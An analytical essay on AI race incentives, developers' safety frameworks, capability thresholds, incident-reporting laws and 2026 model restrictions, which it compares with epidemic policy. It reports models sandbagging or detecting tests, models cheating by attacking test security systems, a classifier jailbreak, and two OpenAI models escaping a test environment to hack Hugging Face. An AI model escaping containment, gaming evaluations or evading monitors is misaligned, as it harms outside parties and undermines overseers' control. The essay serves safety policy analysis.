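Suppose the investment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, ruin would cost each rival $100 billion and the loser gets no share of the prize. Each rival is willing to deploy once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. At a prize of $30 billion, the leader expects to lose $6 billion and the follower $20 billion, so both would be better off if neither deployed. But each would rather deploy and lose $6 billion than be the follower and lose $20 billion. The leader expects to gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds $37.5 billion, and the rivals expect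 a combined gain only if it exceeds $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion the "suicide region". If ruin costs ten times as much, the region extends to $262.5 billion, but the rivals are still willing to deploy at $12.5 billion.

The result depends on what happens when a rival holds back. Let r be the probability of ruin in that case. With S at zero, the advantage of leading is

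πV − I − (1 − π − r)D.

Tan assumes that the other side will deploy an equally dangerous system, so r equals 1 − π and D drops out. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that does not strike usually survives, so r is close to zero and a larger D is a stronger deterrent. In the example, holding back might cut the risk of ruin from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because the delay allows more safety research. The advantage of leading would then fall from $14 billion to $4 billion, and it would disappear if ruin were much more costly.

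If a developer thinks its rival is more careless than it is, r is greater than 1 − π, and a larger D makes the developer *more* eager to lead. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". In the example, a developer that thinks the rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe gains another $10 billion from leading. So the developers who most fear a catastrophe and are most confident in their own care have the strongest reason to hurry.

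Other assumptions lead to a less bleak result. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose whether to race before a race has begun. Mutual restraint is stable in this model if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The assumption that the winner takes all is also a prediction about future systems. Developers currently share the market. 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), relaying Reuters, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 13 percent of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 8 percent.

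One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, a treaty or contract that guaranteed the loser 40 percent would delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for both rivals together. Another remedy is a private liability that falls only on the leader and so does not cancel out. It would have to be 2D, or $200 billion here, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral.

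The equations behind that figure penalize the leader only if its system turns out to be unsafe. But as Tan describes the scheme, a developer forfeits its deposit whenever it deploys without a safety certificate, even if the system turns out to be safe. A guaranteed penalty of $40 billion would have the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing $200 billion, which makes the scheme somewhat less impractical. Both figures count only the two rivals' losses, though. If the rivals are companies, most of the damage falls on people the model leaves out, so the right penalty is larger.

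### Whether restraint spreads

In an epidemic, caution is a strategic substitute, so people take less care when others take more. Speed in an AI race is usually a strategic complement, because a developer gains more by hurrying when its rivals move faster. If one developer slows down and its rivals can see it, they have less reason to hurry. In Tan's model, a leader that can verify that its rival is far behind stops racing and deploys only when the expected benefit justifies the risk.

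But restraint can still fail. If the leading developer pauses, the one just behind may see a chance to get ahead and speed up. Customers can move to a competitor within days. Even if rivals don't change their plans, the most capable models will keep improving at the pace of the developers who haven't paused.

How much one developer reduces the total risk by stopping depends on how the developers' risks combine. If three developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined annual risk is 2.97 percent. If one of them stops, it falls by about a third, to 1.99 percent, and the other two would each have to raise their risk to about 1.5 percent to cancel the reduction. In Tan's model, a developer gains nothing by stopping, because a single deployment determines the whole outcome and the rival will deploy anyway. The example with independent risks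 probably fits accidents inside a company's own systems better, while Tan's model fits misuse, since a criminal needs only one capable AI model.

The events of 2026 support both views of how rivals respond. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, with everyone slowing down although no formal agreement required it. On 12 September Amodei called for slower capability gains, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Yet about a week later, 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Two days after that report, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). When OpenAI then held back its next flagship model over safety concerns, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day.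 The launch gave OpenAI's customers something new to switch to, but Anthropic had surely prepared it in advance, so the timing is weak evidence of how the company responds to a rival's restraint.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic is the most explicit case of a developer changing its safety rules because of rivals. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and eleven others later adopted similar ones. Under this policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

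This promise always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then make the case to the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be unconditional.

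The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned more demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

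Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

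Critics have several objections. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning, which might have moved governments to solve the collective action problem. Publishing a report that says the risk is too high, while justifying going ahead, will not have the same effect. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let the promise appear firmer than it was. Other companies that copied the original policy may now weaken theirs.

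Williams and Freund share some of these concerns but came to view the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A company that keeps such a promise in its policy can either fall behind or invoke the exception, and the exception would tempt it to argue that its own models add little to the danger. They think it is better to admit the constraint and publish more about the risks, although Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They also point out that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

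Both policies depended on what rivals did, as the defence says, but the starting point changed, and with strategic complements that can decide the outcome. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict protections and could relax them if others were lax. Under the new one, it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Two companies following the old rule would remain strict until one saw the other slip, whereas two following the new rule could wait indefinitely for each other to strengthen their commitments first.

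The current version, in force since July 2026, sets out the conditions in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- *Anthropic is ahead:* if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
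- *Competitors are careful:* if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

Under a third, more general clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is clearly better and Anthropic could introduce it at similar cost, but Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything.

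None of the clauses requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Tan's model describes. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and an April update made explicit that it remains free to do so. In November it used this freedom to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks so that it could improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Many things can move a share price in one morning, but investors evidently did not expect a short delay to be ruinous.

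Amodei defends Anthropic's broader strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract employees and customers, so rivals copy them. He writes that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account, although the eleven later safety frameworks also suggest that practices spread.

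He admits that leading works best for this purpose but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. If speed and safety are both complements, so that rivals respond to more of either with more of their own, the outcome depends on which they copy more, and nobody has measured that.

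### Open-weight models and borders

Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity moves to firms or places that the restriction does not cover. Leakage can also happen within one company. According to 虎嗅网, after OpenAI held back its flagship model, it released another that came close to the flagship on core agent tasks at a fifth of the price.

The most lasting form of leakage for AI is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government can quarantine an infected traveller who arrives from a region without restrictions, but it has no comparable way to contain a file on thousands of private computers.

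Open-weight developers usually need some time to match a new closed model, and the delay may vary by ability. For a restriction aimed at hacking, the relevant delay is how long they take to match the model's hacking skills.

The lag between closed models and their open-weight equivalents limits what restricting closed models alone can achieve. Suppose a company finishes a model in January that can find serious software flaws, and an open-weight equivalent will appear in July whatever the company does. If the company gives only defenders access until March, they have two months before the general public can use the model, and another four before anyone can use an equivalent without safeguards. If it holds the model back until October, the open-weight equivalent arrives first. From July onwards, delay no longer keeps the capability from attackers and only denies everyone else the version with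 safeguards.

But the July date may not be fixed. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and copy published methods. To the extent that followers depend on the leaders in this way, holding back a release slows them down too. 吕 reports that Sonnet 5.5 includes filters against distillation, so Anthropic apparently thinks the dependence is real. A company may also test a model internally for two months before releasing it. If followers can start copying it only after the release, defenders with early access have two more months.

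Leakage matters less when the risk is loss of control. If a company stops using a dangerous model for its own research, an open-weight model elsewhere does not recreate that danger inside the company. So a restriction on internal use can reduce some of the risk even if it constrains only a few firms, as long as their rivals do not become more reckless in response.

National laws also don't bind foreign developers, so a Californian statute cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model. 凤凰网 reports that competition from open-weight developers, especially Chinese ones, is adding to the financial pressure on the leading American companies, which makes unilateral restraint more expensive. Amodei wants both safety talks with China and export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz accepts that there are other ways to slow China down and thinks the American lead is large enough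 to allow reasonable precautions. Export controls might lengthen China's lag, but they do not affect models that people have already downloaded.

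## What is measured: infections, AI capability and AI incidents

The argument for restricting AI needs a measure of danger that works as prevalence does in an epidemic, showing how risky each activity is and falling soon after activity does. There are three main candidates:

- *Capability:* what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network without help.
- *The safeguard gap:* how far a model's capability exceeds the protections against it. Protections include the developer's safeguards and society's own defences, such as software that people have patched.
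- *Incident counts:* the number of harmful or nearly harmful events in a given period.

"Safeguard gap" is a term introduced here, although most developers' frameworks rely on the idea. The table compares the three candidates with prevalence.

| | Can anyone observe it directly? | How late is the information? | Can the restricted party influence it? | Does it fall when activity falls? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
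| Prevalence | No, but admissions follow it closely | Days to weeks | Barely | Yes, within weeks |
| Capability | No, developers infer it from tests | Often available before release, though some abilities emerge later | Yes, developers run most of the tests | No |
| Safeguard gap | No, it combines two uncertain estimates | Some weaknesses appear only after release | Yes, through better safeguards or lenient testing | Only if protections improve in the meantime |
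| Incident counts | Yes, if someone notices and reports the events | After the event | Yes, by not looking or not reporting | Usually |

One advantage of measuring AI is that a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas hospital admissions always reflect infections that have already happened.

Capability alone is a poor measure of danger, though. The expected harm from misuse is roughly

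a × f × d,

where a is the number of attempts, f is the fraction that get past the safeguards, and d is the damage from a successful attempt. Capability mainly affects d. OpenAI tested how its models respond to users who try to trick them into helping with forbidden hacking. Its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests, and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The fraction that succeeded was therefore 8.5 percent for Astra and 41 percent for Sol. If real attackers had the same success rates, Astra would be the less dangerous model unless each success did almost five times as much damage.

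But attackers can try again. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts succeed at least once 59 percent of the time with Astra and more than 99 percent of the time with Sol. Astra's advantage shrinks from a factor of five to less than two. So the size of the gap depends on how persistent attackers are, which is hard to learn from testing the model. (OpenAI also has other layers of protection, which these figures leave out.)

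### How developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In the cybersecurity definitions that follow, a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

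| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Remove obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Strong security, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
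| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

Phrases like "reasonably well-defended" need interpretation. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. In Austin, by contrast, anyone who knew the number of hospital admissions could work out which alert stage the rule called for.

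These definitions may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026. It still used the 2025 definitions when it rated Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to comply with Californian and European law, uses nearly the same cybersecurity definitions for its second and third tiers. Its threshold for the harms it covers is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

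Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind also follows, defines its critical threshold for cybersecurity by consequences. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google therefore has to estimate what attackers would do with the model as well as what the model can do. It also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical threshold before the next full assessment. This is like starting a lockdown while hospitals still have free beds. Google may adjust the alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the critical one.

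Anthropic's current policy lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned models in sensitive positions, and one automated research. None is specifically for cybersecurity. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as one.

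Some thresholds depend on effects that take months to appear. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. By the time anyone can confirm this, the company may have several new generations of models. The other definition, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists, is meant to give earlier warning.

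Unlike prevalence, none of these thresholds is a number on a common scale. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

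Perplexity is easy to compute, and developers could compare it across companies if they agreed on the text and the method. But it reflects general ability. Two models with the same perplexity can differ in how well they hack, because developers train them further after they have learned to predict text. Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards. Altman and Brockman would instead base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't propose a number or say who would check compliance.

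### Errors and gaming in capability tests

A test can underestimate a model if the testers do not get its best performance. Users may later find better instructions or connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Its policy at the time also called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but its methods could not reliably establish that margin.

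Tests also become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do, and OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data. It therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

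According to OpenAI's governance framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A model that fails at easy hacking tasks is unlikely to manage hard ones, but a model that succeeds at them may still fail at hard ones. Failure is good evidence only if the model did its best, and a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds sandbagging that it cannot overcome, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate the results, whereas counting patients in a hospital does not change how a virus spreads.

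The developer can also influence the result. It usually chooses, runs and interprets the tests, and a finding that its model is dangerous can delay a product worth billions. A bar owner who wants to reopen has no such control over hospital admissions. Outside testing reduces this problem, but under OpenAI's 2025 framework the company decides when a model needs it.

### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

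As models approach a threshold, it becomes harder to show that they are still below it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, partly to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

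OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has done so. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did this with Astra in August 2026, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating.

Restricting on suspicion makes sense when a missed danger costs much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the expected cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and F the cost of restricting a safe one. Restriction has the lower expected cost if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

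p > F / (F + M).

If M is 19 times F, the developer should act once p exceeds 5 percent, so it should not go ahead if it is only 90 percent sure that the model is below the threshold.

False alarms can still do harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter security that greatly delayed the company's research, and monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, including cyber defence, so a false alarm can reduce safety as well as profits.

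If tests can no longer rule out danger for any new model, every new model triggers the restriction. Such a precaution may be sensible, but it is no longer state-contingent, because it applies to dangerous and safe models alike. OpenAI was already close to this point in December 2025, when it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity.

### Why capability does not recover

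If all contact stopped during an epidemic, the second SIR equation would reduce to

dI/dt = −γI.

With γ at 0.1, prevalence would halve about every seven days. AI capability doesn't decline on its own in this way. If every company stopped training models tomorrow, existing models would be just as capable a year later, and they might do more damage as people found better ways to use them. So a rule that restricts a model above a certain capability, and lifts the restriction when its capability drops below that level, would never lift it.

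There are partial exceptions. A company can delete a model or withdraw it from customers, although the knowledge of how to build it remains. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models covers those that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems, so Anthropic could bring a model back below the threshold by removing some of that access.

For most thresholds, though, a restriction can end safely only when the safeguard gap closes. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy explicitly allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI likewise judged Astra safe enough to release because of its safeguards, although the model was still rated Critical.

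Defences outside the company can also close the gap, more quickly for some dangers than for others. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach its cybersecurity threshold, partly because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model. It is less optimistic about some biological and chemical threats, because defences against them are hard to build. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer. A restriction on hacking ability could therefore end sooner than one on help with biological weapons.

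Two of the frameworks also let a company relax its protections because of rivals, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did. OpenAI may do so only if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds little harm if attackers can already use the first. But the total danger has risen, so the rule loosens protections when danger is higher, like an epidemic rule that reopens bars because infections are high.

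### Incident reports in law

An incident indicator is a count or report of harmful or near-harmful events, used to gauge current danger. Its advantage over a capability test is that it reflects what happens in the world, including how well safeguards work against real attackers. Since 2026, California has required developers to report some of these events.

Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

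- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

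The first three require actual harm, so the law leaves out many near misses. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would apparently have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Both deadlines are short compared with the months between major models, but an AI agent can complete a cyberattack in hours, well before either deadline.

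Neither law makes incident reports trigger a restriction on training or release, however many are filed. California can fine a large developer for failing to report an incident but not simply for having one. An incident could still lead to a restriction indirectly, because the California law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and a framework could say that certain incidents stop a release. OpenAI's governance framework has no such rule, but it commits the company to investigating incidents, fixing their causes and reporting them where the law requires it. Google's framework considers the frequency and severity of past incidents when judging safeguards, among other factors, but sets no numerical threshold.

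OpenAI has the closest thing to an automatic trigger. Its monitoring system alerts staff if a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary during training or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule applies to a single task or training run and does not restrict the model as a whole.

A legal trigger based on incident counts would have to adjust for changes in use and monitoring. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. A company that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents, much as confirmed infections rise when more people take tests. A rule that restricted companies after a certain number of reports would therefore reward them for monitoring less. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements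 and reporting protocols, which would make counts easier to compare but would not remove this incentive.

### What a clean record proves

Counting works well for infections because they are common. If a city's hospitals admit 100 patients in a week, chance alone makes the count uncertain by only about 20 percent either way. The catastrophes that AI restrictions are meant to prevent have not happened, and the absence of a rare event is weak evidence about its probability.

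Suppose that a law, like some of the proposals for risk ceilings, allowed AI development only while the risk of a catastrophe stayed below 1 percent a month. If the monthly risk is a constant p, the chance of getting through n months without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

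which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A record that supports a ceiling of 1 percent therefore needs about 300 clean months, or 25 years. ChatGPT had been public for 48 months at the end of November 2026. Even if every one of those months counts as clean, the record alone rules out only monthly risks above about 6 percent, which is equivalent to 53 percent a year.

The assumption of a constant risk is also too generous, because the models of 2022 were far less capable than today's. If the count of months restarts with each major model, it stays low. For a model that has been in use for three months, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the monthly risk.

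A defender of risk ceilings can reply that near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so tracking them allows risk to be estimated sooner. Suppose that one near miss in twenty would turn into a catastrophe. Fifteen months without a near miss would put the rate of near misses below about 3/15, or 0.2 a month, and the risk of catastrophe below 0.2/20, or 1 percent a month. Reaching the same bound by counting only catastrophes would take 300 months without one. Three near misses in a year would imply a risk of about 1.25 percent a month, and the developer would have to stop. However, the figure of one in twenty is a guess, and a catastrophe might happen without any near misses first.

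Tests produce evidence even faster, because the same formula applies to trials as well as months. A developer can run 300 trials in a day, and if the model behaves well in all of them, its failure rate in such trials is probably below 1 percent. In one OpenAI test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. A difference this large is informative even if the trials are not perfectly realistic.

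Turning a test result into a monthly risk is harder, because the developer has to estimate how often real users put the model in a similar situation, how often a failure would lead to disaster, and whether the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. A failure rate just under 1 percent would satisfy the 300-trial test, but a model that faced such situations a million times a month could still fail almost 10,000 times.

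## AI restrictions triggered in 2026

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models because of their hacking abilities, and the US government intervened twice. Only one of these restrictions followed from a capability threshold the developer had published in advance.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally. The model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme for defenders called *Project Glasswing*. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, to find and repair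 flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company's scaling policy did not require this decision. The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks it does cover to be low.

In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic wrote in April that before a wider release it needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it would first try them on a less dangerous model. It didn't specify how much progress would be enough.

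On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

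Anthropic had worked on these safeguards for months and doubled the staff assigned to them in the month before the launch, so the safeguards were presumably almost ready on 2 June. But since Anthropic had published no standard for them, outsiders cannot tell whether they improved enough or the company lowered its requirements.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests. Anthropic says they detect requests about hacking, distillation and most of biology and chemistry, and pass those requests to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, went only to Glasswing partners.

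The restriction therefore continued, but it applied to certain requests instead of to everyone outside a small group. Similarly, in the epidemic models, a planner who can identify infected people isolates them and lets everyone else live almost normally. A classifier serves the same purpose as the infection test, and it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If they intervened in exactly 5 percent, and one session in a thousand were a real attempt at misuse, at least 49 of every 50 flagged sessions would be harmless.

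Classifiers can also miss dangerous requests, especially from users who try to get around them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic went ahead with the general release without waiting for software makers to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A week earlier, it had written that the bottleneck in cybersecurity was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. On the safeguard gap, Anthropic improved its own protections, but many of society's protections were probably still incomplete.

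Waiting much longer might have gained little, because rivals were catching up. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK institute's simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by 12 June, so the defenders' head start on that test lasted at most about nine weeks, although OpenAI's safeguards may have kept ordinary users from fully using this ability.

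### Two government interventions

The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 became public. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed triggered this restriction. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify some software flaws despite its classifiers and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

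Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have feared that the technique would unlock more than the researchers had shown.

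The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but caused more false alarms during routine programming.

The dispute was hard to settle because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a technique on four points: how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right.

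While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a source, that the model's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request. OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Only around 20 organisations had access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

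OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical threshold. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI's framework would have allowed a general release with safeguards, so the government was applying a stricter, unpublished standard.

OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it further. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official replied that companies need no government permission, because an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing.

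Both interventions resembled England's tiers, where ministers weighed several factors without a numerical trigger. Officials could respond quickly to situations no rule covered, but developers could not predict which model would lead to a restriction or which improvements would end it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models broke out of the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which did most of the hacking. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

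A limit on public release would not have prevented this. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, which it has since deactivated. Sol was already public, but OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test to find out what the models could do without them. Based on later tests, the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited outside access to Sol at the government's request. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents in an internal test, and they decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, another team had already seen agents using the internet without permission, but no restriction on the tests followed. OpenAI took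 a week to notice the breach, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026).

In an epidemic, such a delay would come mostly from the time between infection and hospital admission. Here the warnings arrived early, but no OpenAI rule required anyone to stop. OpenAI now has a rule to address this failure: staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes.

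Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that European reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

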